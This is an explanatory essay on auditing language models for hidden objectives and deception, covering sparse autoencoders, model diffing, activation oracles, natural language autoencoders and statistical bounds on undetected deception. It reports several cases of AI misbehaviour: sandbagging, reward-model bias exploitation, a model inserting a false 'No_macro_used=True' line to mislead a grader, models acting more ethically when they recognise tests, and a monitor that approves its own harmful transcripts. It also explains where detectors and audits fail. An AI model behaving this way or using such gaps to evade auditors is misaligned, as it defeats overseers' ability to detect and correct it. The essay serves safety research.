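The documents used to plant an objective can also help auditors find it. When asked to continue raw text, a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may produce another such document. With generated prompts, this technique succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained models taught by imitation not to confess, and 82.6% with those taught by KTO. It helped far less with models trained on conversations. A model that acquired an objective by pursuing rewards may never have read a description of it, so both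 the 58.0% average and the technique's lead over the others could be misleading.

Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform automatically. A model that had to work out when and how to sandbag might be easier to detect, because it might reveal more in its written reasoning or have clearer internal representations of what it was doing. But it might also adapt to the audit and resist attempts to reveal its abilities.

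Researchers have also found unplanted behaviours, mostly by reading what models write. A language model that scanned 11,060 AuditBench transcripts detected that some targets continued past the end of their replies and made up the user's next message. Nobody had known to look for this behaviour, which came from a mistake in the KTO training data rather than a deceptive objective. An average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

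Developers use similar methods on their own models. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent, built for the alignment assessment of Claude 4, that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also found behaviours described in the system card Anthropic published with Claude 4, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss". Because the agent works through conversation, its success doesn't show whether probes, steering or SAEs would have found the same things.

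### Would a canonical basis have helped?

None of these auditors had a canonical feature basis, but three human teams found the planted objective, and the AI agent found it in more than half of its runs with the best tool. An open-ended audit can therefore succeed without such a basis, at least when the behaviour is planted.

Nobody could repeat these audits with a canonical basis, so the failures don't show that one would have been useless. It might have separated latent 30277's response to chemistry from its role in exploiting reward-model biases, making that role easier to notice. It would have helped less with the model that faked its solutions to programming problems, because the agent already had a relevant latent but did not ask the right questions. It would not have helped when the prompts never activated the relevant features.

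The sandbagging game is perhaps the best case for needing a canonical feature basis. The auditors had correct evidence about Cedar but set it aside because they could not tell what their probes were detecting. A feature known to represent deliberate underperformance would have been harder to dismiss. But Cedar may not have had such a feature. Taylor and colleagues suspect that training it to imitate a weaker model may have taught it to give worse answers without representing itself as holding back.

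## Can an audit find what its feature vocabulary leaves out?

Even if Cedar did represent itself as holding back, the SAE the researchers tried on it might have had no latent for this. An SAE's labelled latents are the audit's feature vocabulary, the fixed list that the auditor reads. They account for only part of each activation, and the rest is reconstruction error.

### What is in the reconstruction error?

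Subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the activation gives the error:

$$e=x-\hat{x}.$$

Suppose an activation is (3, 2, 1) and an SAE has two latents, which respond only to the first two numbers. The SAE reconstructs the activation as (3, 2, 0), so the error is (0, 0, 1). If the third number were 0 or 5, the latents' activations would be the same. An auditor who reads only the latents learns nothing about the third number, however accurate their labels are.

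In real models the error is often large. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained dictionaries on four models at a time, and their reconstructions missed 31–53%.

These percentages don't show how much the missing part affects the model's output. Wu and Che also replaced each model's activations with the reconstructions and measured the change in its next-token probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. One dictionary missed more of the variance for Qwen 2.5 7B (53%) than for OLMo 2 7B (38%), but the divergence was smaller for Qwen (about 0.18) than for OLMo (about 0.44). Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so an objective that is rarely active would barely affect them.

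A linear probe can use the error, because its score is

$$w\cdot x+b=w\cdot\hat{x}+w\cdot e+b,$$

and labelled examples determine which directions in $e$ get weight. In an open-ended audit, the auditor has no such examples and needs something else to show which part of the activation is worth examining. A second model can do this if it resembles the first but lacks the objective.

### Comparing two versions of a model

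The simplest comparison subtracts one model's activations from the other's on the same text. It needs no dictionary, so it leaves nothing out at this stage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 33 models finetuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. It compares each model with its original on 10,000 samples of web text and averages the difference at each of the first five tokens.

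The average differences were related to the extra training, even though the web text was not. When the researchers inserted a difference into a prompt that makes the model name related words, 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. They also used the differences as steering vectors. With this steering, the model trained to hold false beliefs about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about a cake-baking method.

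An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the 33 models. The best agent without the results could send 50 prompts and identified the topic for 39%. The agent with the results received high grades on the details of the training for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

The researchers think the traces are so clear because every training example shared a topic, which let the model reduce its training loss by always representing that topic. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along the average difference with the original model's value. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three small models, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

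The traces were weaker when the training data was less uniform. When equal amounts of unrelated text were mixed in, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left minimal traces or none. The 91% result is therefore a success for the method but equally a reason for caution about relying on model organisms, because a model that acquired an objective during broad training might show no such traces.

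The method also assumes that the earlier version lacks the objective, because subtraction removes whatever the two models share. An auditor can compare the model with a still earlier version, and Minder and colleagues got similar results when they compared some of the narrowly trained models with versions from before chat training. Averaging can also hide an objective that affects few texts. If an objective shifts the activation by 10 units on one text in 10,000, it shifts the average by only 0.001.

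An auditor can instead use a crosscoder to compare two models latent by latent. Wu and Che describe a crosscoder as an SAE trained on both models together. Each latent has one activity $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model. If a latent's direction is long in the new model and has almost no length in the old one, the latent probably represents something specific to the new model. The auditor has to choose the threshold for this difference in length, and Wu and Che cite analyses in which one common sparsity penalty created misleading differences. A crosscoder also has its own reconstruction error.

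### A reference atlas of several models

Wu and Che's reference feature atlas, from July 2026, compares a new model with a whole panel of others. First, they train one shared dictionary of 65,536 latents on four open models. All four models process the same text, and an encoder turns their activations into a single list of latent activities $z$. A separate decoder $D_i$ then rebuilds each model's activation from that list:

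$$\hat{h}_i=D_i z.$$

To audit a fifth model, they run it on the same text as the panel, leave the encoder unchanged, and fit only a linear decoder $D_\star$ for the new model. The labels on the shared latents stay the same, so nobody has to interpret them again. Finally, they take what this decoder fails to rebuild,

$$r=h_\star-D_\star z,$$

and train a second, smaller SAE on it. Its latents are the candidates for features outside the panel.

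The activities $z$ come entirely from the other four models, so the remainder $r$ is the part of the new model's activation that a linear decoder cannot predict from the panel's latents.

Wu and Che tested this on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, holding each out of the panel in turn. They planted three objectives in each model, one at a time, by adding a small set of trained weights called an adapter. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles and to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They trained the second SAE on transcripts in which the model pursued the objective and on harmless control transcripts, then ranked the latents by how much more active they were on the first group. In all six paired runs (three random seeds per model), the top latent was the one for the planted objective.

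For comparison, an ordinary SAE's first relevant latent ranked 12th on average, and a crosscoder's ranked 9th. Wu and Che trained these alternatives only for Mistral. The difference may also matter less in practice than it appears, because an auditor who inspected the top 20 latents, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, would probably have found the objective with any of the three methods. The atlas mainly reduces the work for each new model. The SAE and crosscoder each needed 400 million tokens of training, while the atlas needed a linear fit on about 53,000 tokens and a few hundred transcripts.

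A more serious limit is that the transcripts already showed the objective. The latent for the dessert brand responded to phrases such as "Consider Lunaria Mousse". An auditor who had those transcripts, already separated from the controls, could have read the brand name in them. The experiment does show that the method can trace a visible behaviour to a few directions. Steering against the top six latents reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, though Wu and Che caution that such interventions can make answers generic.

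When they compared Qwen with a panel of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo models, they also found a group of unexplained latents that they had not planted. These latents were for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest and putting law and order above individual rights. Steering against them cut law-and-order framing on selected political prompts from 100% to 42% and left responses to 100 unrelated prompts essentially unchanged. This is closer to a real open-ended audit, but the researchers still chose to compare political transcripts with neutral ones, and nobody knows what a complete answer would have contained.

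"Outside the panel" also has a narrow meaning. If all four panel models flattered their users, the shared dictionary could learn flattery as a normal feature, and flattery in a fifth model would not stand out. Wu and Che note that a panel with models closer to Qwen's lineage might have absorbed the political latents in the same way. A feature can also end up in the remainder even though the panel has it, because the shared dictionary misses 31–53% of the variance in the panel's own models. Mistral's unexplained share was 59% when it was held out, and 35% even when it belonged to the panel. The second SAE does not reconstruct the remainder perfectly, so some of the activation stays outside both dictionaries.

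### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Instead of comparing models, an auditor can train one to describe activations in words. The activation oracles in AuditBench, for example, do this by answering questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made such an oracle from a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, they add an activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

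$$h'_i=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The scaling makes $v_i$ as long as $h_i$, so the oracle gets the direction of the activation but not its length.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answered questions about the behaviour of a model that had followed an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

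None of the examples came from a model with a secret, but the oracles could sometimes extract one. In one test, models gave users hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal information. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the activation differences that Minder and colleagues had used. Without any tuning for the task, it helped an agent about as much as the original method did.

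The oracle often guesses wrong, and it answers even when it has little evidence. It may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, which tells an auditor nothing they couldn't learn by reading the transcript. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). Their most effective change was to the training questions. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. It made up fewer details and its answers were less vague, but it still hallucinated often.

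Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly helps identify its more reliable answers. In a secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were right. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of them. Out of 100 cases, an auditor would get about 18 correct answers, one wrong answer, and no answer for the other 81. This is useful for collecting leads, but it would miss many secrets in the unanswered cases.

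A "no" from an oracle is even weaker evidence. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation contains. On questions about flattery, one was right only half the time, though the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. An auditor who asked "Is the model hiding something?" could therefore be reassured by a "No" that reflects only the oracle's bias.

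The auditor also has to think of the question. This makes an activation oracle less suitable for finding an unknown objective, though the auditor can ask open questions such as "What is the model's goal?"

### Describing activations without a question

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It resembles an SAE, but puts a paragraph of English where the SAE has a list of active latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a study by Anthropic, built it from two copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

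$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

This formula doesn't require the explanation to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. To check for a private code, they paraphrased explanations or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

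English can express far more than any list of latents, but the explanations still leave something out. These autoencoders have a reconstruction error too, capturing 60–80% of the variance, and each covers a single layer. An explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so explaining every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In a safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but one explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

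To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 explanations indicated it. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned a test in writing. In 50 transcripts of real coding work, the rate was 4%. The rate on tests fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

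On the blackmail test in the same experiment, the model's replies more often mentioned a suspicion of being tested than the explanations did. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long, so they often skipped the passage containing the suspicion. But even the explanations for tokens next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

A case from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, is closer to deception. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. The autoencoder's explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, so the explanations added only a motive.

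Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the 2025 auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits biases in reward models. This time they trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder only on general text. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Some of the natural language autoencoder's explanations named that idea, and a few even mentioned the invented Oxford study. AI agents that could use this autoencoder discovered the objective in some runs without access to the model's training data, while the SAE did not reliably help.

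This is the best evidence here that an audit can find an objective its feature vocabulary lacks. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the suspect model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so the knowledge was already in its weights. The result also depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network included specific habits but not reward-model bias, so an auditor who had trained only that one would have missed the objective.

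### Does a good reconstruction make a true explanation?

Many of the explanations contain false details. One explanation of a text on Korean history named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific claims, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check these claims against the text, but nobody can check a claim about the model's motives that way.

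In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argued that the training objective does nothing to make such claims true. They imagine an explanation in two parts. The first part lists words that set off the activation, such as "sorry", and the second says that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list of words may be all that the reconstructor needs. If two explanations $z$ and $z'$ satisfy

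$$\mathrm{AR}(z)=\mathrm{AR}(z'),$$

they get the same reward for reconstruction, even if $z'$ replaces the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The objective rewards identifying the activation and is indifferent to what the explanation claims the activation does.

Some of Anthropic's results fit this argument. Removing true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated ones, so a false claim can evidently help the reconstruction if it is close to the subject. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training. All these claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about motives.

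The strongest reply comes from experiments that edit the explanations. When researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a hidden note that even numbers earn a reward, it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector, which made the model give odd numbers much more often. This shows that the part of the activation that changed with the wording influences the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that it does not establish whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or an inclination towards certain answers. They make a similar point about awareness of being tested, since a representation of artificial-looking prompts would also weaken when the prompts became more realistic.

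Šekrst and Geld are right that reconstruction cannot certify an explanation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that it can. They treat explanations as hypotheses and test them by other means. Šekrst and Geld's more worrying claim is that no other means exist for hidden objectives and strategic deception, the cases that matter most. That seems too strong for many objectives. If an explanation attributes the chocolate in a recipe to reward-model bias, an auditor can tell the model that reward models have started to penalise chocolate and see whether the chocolate disappears. The problem is harder for a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test, because its behaviour during the auditor's check may be misleading.

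They propose reporting claims about purpose separately and testing a sample of them by editing and steering. This would catch some false claims but would not reveal what the verbaliser omits. A model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that cannot state its trigger, although other methods can detect it.

### Starting from behaviour

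An auditor can also wait until the model does something odd before examining its activations. The auditor doesn't need a feature vocabulary to notice odd behaviour, whether its cause lies in an SAE's latents or in its reconstruction error. The cause is also easier to find, because the auditor knows which transcripts to examine and at which token the behaviour begins.

Two of the Opus 4.6 investigations worked this way. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt containing the word "vodka" got a reply in Russian, and still did when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The natural language autoencoder's explanations had mentioned Russian well before that word, as if the model had already inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone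 had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

In the other investigation, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. From the transcript alone, this could be deliberate concealment. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then used that answer. An independent analysis of how individual latents influenced the reply supported this account. The explanations did include references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The internal evidence helped them decide what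 kind of behaviour they had found, which reading more transcripts might not have settled.

In place of a canonical basis, this approach depends on a set of prompts that brings the behaviour out. If a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 test conversations have only about a 10% chance of including it. Well-chosen prompts improve the odds, but an auditor may not know which prompts to choose. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the agents without activation differences could still compare the two models' replies to 50 prompts of their own, but they usually failed to work out what the extra training had been about.

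The formula also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The explanations from Opus 4.6 suggest that it often represents a situation as a test without writing that it is one. A model that deceived only when it thought nobody was checking would produce very few examples of deception in an evaluation, so an auditor who waited for odd behaviour might never have a transcript to start from.

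## What would it take to rule deception out?

An auditor who finds no deception may have an honest model, or one that deceives only in situations the tests left out. Testing can't cover every situation. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Researchers at Anthropic hoped to avoid this problem by checking the model's features instead of its inputs, since a list of features, however long, is finite.

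### The hope of checking every feature

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic explains that safety researchers would like to make claims such as "a model will never lie". A test on inputs from some distribution $D$ estimates an average,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{the model lies on }x],$$

while "never" is a claim about every input, including those unlike anything in the test. The average can be close to zero even though the claim is false. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate that covers all of a model's behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative. It would require researchers to solve superposition and to cope with the size of large models. He also finds it unclear how to define the "deliberate" failures that matter most.

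The Anthropic researchers who proposed the idea in 2022 had in mind the claim that a model's features for deception take no part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation. They expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, so the auditor would not be looking for a model without such features. To establish the claim, the auditor would need to know how the features act on each other as well as what they are.

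By 2024, Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Spending one minute on each latent would take about 280 working years. Templeton and colleagues could not inspect them all, so they mostly searched with prompts about concepts they had chosen in advance. They left open whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem. They also believed that many features are spread over several layers, so a list taken from one layer may contain only parts of them. They wrote that interpretability findings must hold on inputs unlike the ones studied if they are to support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use).

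Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still expressed a similar ambition in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He pointed out that developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and hoped that looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to share this hope. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), which he wrote in a personal capacity, begins with the argument for it. A sophisticated deceiver can say whatever its developers want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake the internal computation behind its words. On this argument, looking inside a model is the only way to be sure it is honest.

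Nanda now thinks it is a double standard to take the flaws of behavioural tests seriously but ignore equally deep flaws in interpretability. Superposition and the errors of current tools would prevent very confident conclusions even about a model that could not hide its thoughts.

Nanda's strongest point is that an auditor may find a deceptive circuit, but finding none doesn't prove the model has none, because the search may have missed it. He asks how much of the model anyone must understand to rule deception out, and whether 90% would be enough, or 99%, or 99.99%. He doubts that any method will be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

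Nanda is not very confident in this forecast about future research. Large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs, or inspect every SAE latent in detail. They could then complete the 280 working years of inspection, but inspection would still miss features that aren't in the dictionary.

One reader of the post proposed running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could discard the remaining 0.1%, whatever it contained. With an SAE, this would mean passing the reconstruction to the next layer and discarding the reconstruction error. An auditor could then remove a hidden objective without finding it, provided it was in the discarded part. But another reader knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

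The reconstruction may also contain information that the labels leave out, for example in the exact strength of each latent. Suppose a latent labeled "French" has strength 2.0 on some texts and 2.1 on others, and later layers respond to the difference. The label is correct in both cases but omits the yes-or-no fact that the difference encodes. If 300 latents are active on a token, they could encode 300 such facts.

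### From full understanding to partial checks

Later in 2025, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. It would instead work on safety problems where it could measure success, trying the simplest methods first. One reason was its experience with SAEs, on which it had spent much of 2024. Part of that work went into designs with lower reconstruction error, but the team didn't know what a lower but nonzero error would let anyone conclude. It now sees no sign that the error will go away.

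The team mentions self-repair as another obstacle. When researchers remove part of a network, other parts may compensate, so a feature may still contribute to a behaviour even if removing it leaves that behaviour unchanged. An auditor would therefore have trouble clearing a suspicious feature by removing it.

The DeepMind team does not claim that ambitious reverse engineering is useless or should stop, and it can't rule out that more time and investment would make the approach work. Sharkey and colleagues likewise treat the foundations of reverse engineering as open problems. One of these problems, the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, makes enumeration especially difficult because nobody can show that a list of features is complete without a criterion for what belongs on it.

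### Which canonical properties does a guarantee need?

Suppose these practical obstacles disappeared. A guarantee would still need coverage, meaning that the auditor's description includes everything through which an objective could affect behaviour. Let $z(x)$ be the description of what happens inside the model on input $x$, and let $y(x)$ be the probabilities the model gives to its possible replies. The description covers the behaviour if some function $g$ satisfies

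$$y(x)=g(z(x))\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

Coverage ensures that two inputs with the same description always lead to the same behaviour. Without it, the model could lie on only one of two inputs that look identical to the auditor.

Capturing most of an activation's variance is not enough to rule deception out. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.03, and the model lies whenever the second is above its average. A description that leaves out the second number captures 99.9% of the variance but gives the auditor no information about whether the model is lying.

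Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since the raw activations of every layer satisfy the equation, but nobody can identify an objective from them. The auditor needs a description that covers the behaviour and is simple enough for somebody to work out what $g$ does with it.

Ruling out deception does not require a unique feature basis. Any two complete descriptions of a model imply the same behaviour, so two teams that reason correctly from them will reach the same verdict. For example, let $x_1$ be how much the model would lose by telling the truth and $x_2$ how likely anyone is to check, and suppose the model lies whenever $x_1>x_2$. One team lists $x_1$ and $x_2$. The other lists the sum $u=x_1+x_2$ and the difference $v=x_1-x_2$, and finds that the model lies whenever $v>0$. Both teams identify the same lies, even though their lists have no entry in common.

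This argument fails if the teams judge the entries one at a time. A model can reasonably represent both what it would lose by telling the truth and how likely it is to be checked, so the first team would find nothing wrong. The second team would be alarmed, because its list has an entry that amounts to "lying would be advantageous". A unique list would make the teams agree, but if it were the list with the two innocent entries, both teams would find nothing wrong. The mistake is in the rule they used, because a model can be deceptive even if no single entry looks suspicious.

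Atomic entries are easier to interpret, because compound entries spread a concept across many entries and are easy to label incompletely, as happens with absorption. If a model represents 1,000 subjects and 10 kinds of falsehood, an auditor could describe its falsehoods completely with 1,010 atomic entries or 10,000 compound ones. But an auditor who knew exactly what each compound entry did would reach the same verdict with either list.

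Dividing entries further can even make a list harder to read. In the example of the model that lies when $x_1>x_2$, dividing "lying would pay" into its parts replaces a suspicious entry with two that look harmless.

### Why a canonical basis would not be enough

Even if a set of features were unique, complete and atomic, somebody would still have to label each feature from examples, and examples can mislead. Templeton and colleagues chose four latents with straightforward meanings and had Claude 3 Opus judge about 1,000 activations of each against its description. Strong activations fitted the descriptions very well, but weaker ones less so. A latent for transport infrastructure, such as trains and tunnels, was weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which holes to use. This mismatch is harmless, but it shows that a latent labelled from its strongest examples may also respond to something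 the label doesn't mention.

Correctly labelled features can also combine into a harmful plan. A model needs to represent whether people are likely to check its work, since that helps it write suitable explanations. It also needs to represent whether a task has failed. If it leaves failures out of its reports when nobody is likely to check, the problem is how it uses these two features together. A dictionary of 34 million latents has about 560 trillion pairs, too many to examine individually. The auditor would have to study the circuits instead, and Templeton and colleagues expected interference between features to make this difficult.

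An objective may also be inactive on every input the auditor tries. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought better training might reduce this share, so many of these latents are probably failures of training. But a latent that is active on average once in 100 million tokens would have a 90% chance of being inactive throughout such a sample, and the auditor would then have no examples from which to label it.

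The problem is worse if the model recognises tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes such a case. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, made from a single contrasting pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%.

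We can't infer from the 8% how often the model misbehaves in use. The steering only partly suppressed its awareness, so the rate without any suspicion could be higher. Steering can also cause misbehaviour as a side effect, a possibility the DeepMind team considers a core difficulty of such experiments. Some of the misbehaviour may not have been deception. Still, the case makes a score of 0% much less reassuring. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and SAEs did no better than the simple vector. Nanda used the example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), to argue for research whose usefulness can be demonstrated on concrete tasks.

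In principle, someone who understood every circuit could find an inactive objective from the connections between features, without activating it. An auditor who only checks which features are active during tests cannot do this, even with a canonical list of features.

### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose a model deceives in a share $p$ of trials and a detector has recall $r$. Each trial then has a probability $pr$ of containing deception that the detector catches. The chance of catching none in $n$ independent trials is

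$$(1-pr)^n .$$

To get an upper limit for $p$ with 95% confidence, we set this chance to 0.05 and solve for $p$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the result for a large number of trials is approximately

$$p\le\frac{3}{nr}.$$

If an auditor runs 3,000 trials with a recall of 80% and gets no alarms, the limit is

$$\frac{3}{3000\times0.8}=0.00125=0.125\%,$$

or one trial in 800. A service with a million conversations a day could therefore have up to 1,250 deceptive ones every day and still be consistent with this result. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3.75 million trials without an alarm.

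The limit depends heavily on recall:

| Recall for the kind of deception in question | Upper limit after 3,000 trials without an alarm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.125% |
| 40% | 0.25% |
| 18.9% | 0.53% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0% | None |

Zhang and colleagues' probe for falsification has a recall of 18.9% at a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. At that threshold, 3,000 honest turns would produce about 30 false alarms. To get none, the auditor would probably need a stricter threshold, which would lower the recall further. The auditor could instead investigate the alarms, but then the limit holds only if the auditor never dismisses a real one.

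Recall is also an estimate. If the detector caught 80 of 100 known cases, its true recall could be as low as about 72%, which raises the limit to 0.14%. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence could be as low as 90%.

If recall is zero, $(1-pr)^n$ equals 1 for any value of $p$, so even 3 million trials put no limit on $p$. An average recall can hide this, as in the hypothetical case of absorption, where the "deceiving" latent had a recall of 99% overall but zero for deliberate test failures. Nobody has measured the recall for a kind of deception that nobody has thought of, so the auditor can't state a limit for it.

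The limit also applies only to situations like the tests, so it doesn't rule out deception elsewhere by a model that is honest whenever it recognises a test. FAR.AI's Deception Team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that high confidence from extensive testing would require checking every high-risk situation in which people might use the model. Optimising a model against a detector can make the detector less effective, so recall measured beforehand may no longer apply.

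### What could a safety case claim?

Several imperfect detectors can catch more deception than one if they don't all miss the same cases. Suppose one detector has a recall of 80% and another 60%. If their misses are independent, both miss a case 8% of the time. The combined recall is 92%, and the limit after 3,000 trials without an alarm falls to 0.11%. If the second detector catches only cases that the first also catches, the combined recall stays at 80%, and the second detector adds only false alarms.

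FAR.AI built a model that shows how several monitors can miss the same deception. As a monitor, it judged nearly all transcripts accurately, but it always approved its own transcripts when they contained help with biological weapons, even though no label identified which model had written them. Ten copies of this monitor would be no better than one, because they would all miss the same transcripts. A linear probe has no goals and can't collude in this way, although it may fail on kinds of deception unlike its training examples.

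Nanda values interpretability mainly because it may fail in different ways from behavioural tests. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that developers need several methods that each add some confidence. His suggestions for behavioural tests include asking many copies of a model the same questions to look for inconsistencies, and editing a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested. A reader of his post expected advanced models to reason in ways that people can't observe, in which case editing the written reasoning might achieve little.

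An open-ended audit provides a different kind of evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find such an objective 58% of the time, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench. If honest models always pass, a clean audit lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.10\times0.42}{0.10\times0.42+0.90}\approx4.5\%.$$

If an audit is half as likely to find objectives that develop naturally as planted ones, the probability falls only to 7.3%. The audit is worth doing either way, but most of the developer's confidence comes from the initial guess of 10%.

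A developer with both kinds of evidence could claim that particular kinds of deception occur less often than a stated rate in situations like those tested. The developer could also say that auditors with a known success rate at finding planted objectives had looked for others and found none. Neither claim rules deception out, so the safety case would also have to show that what a deceptive model could do is limited. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards for models that may be working against their developers, usually try to show that a model can't cause certain harms even if it tries. FAR.AI's team thinks current control methods can't provide high-confidence guarantees either.

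Whether the evidence is good enough depends on how the model will be used. A limit of 0.125% might be acceptable for a model that drafts reports for people to check, but it would be much too high for one that could poison the training data of its successors in a single conversation.
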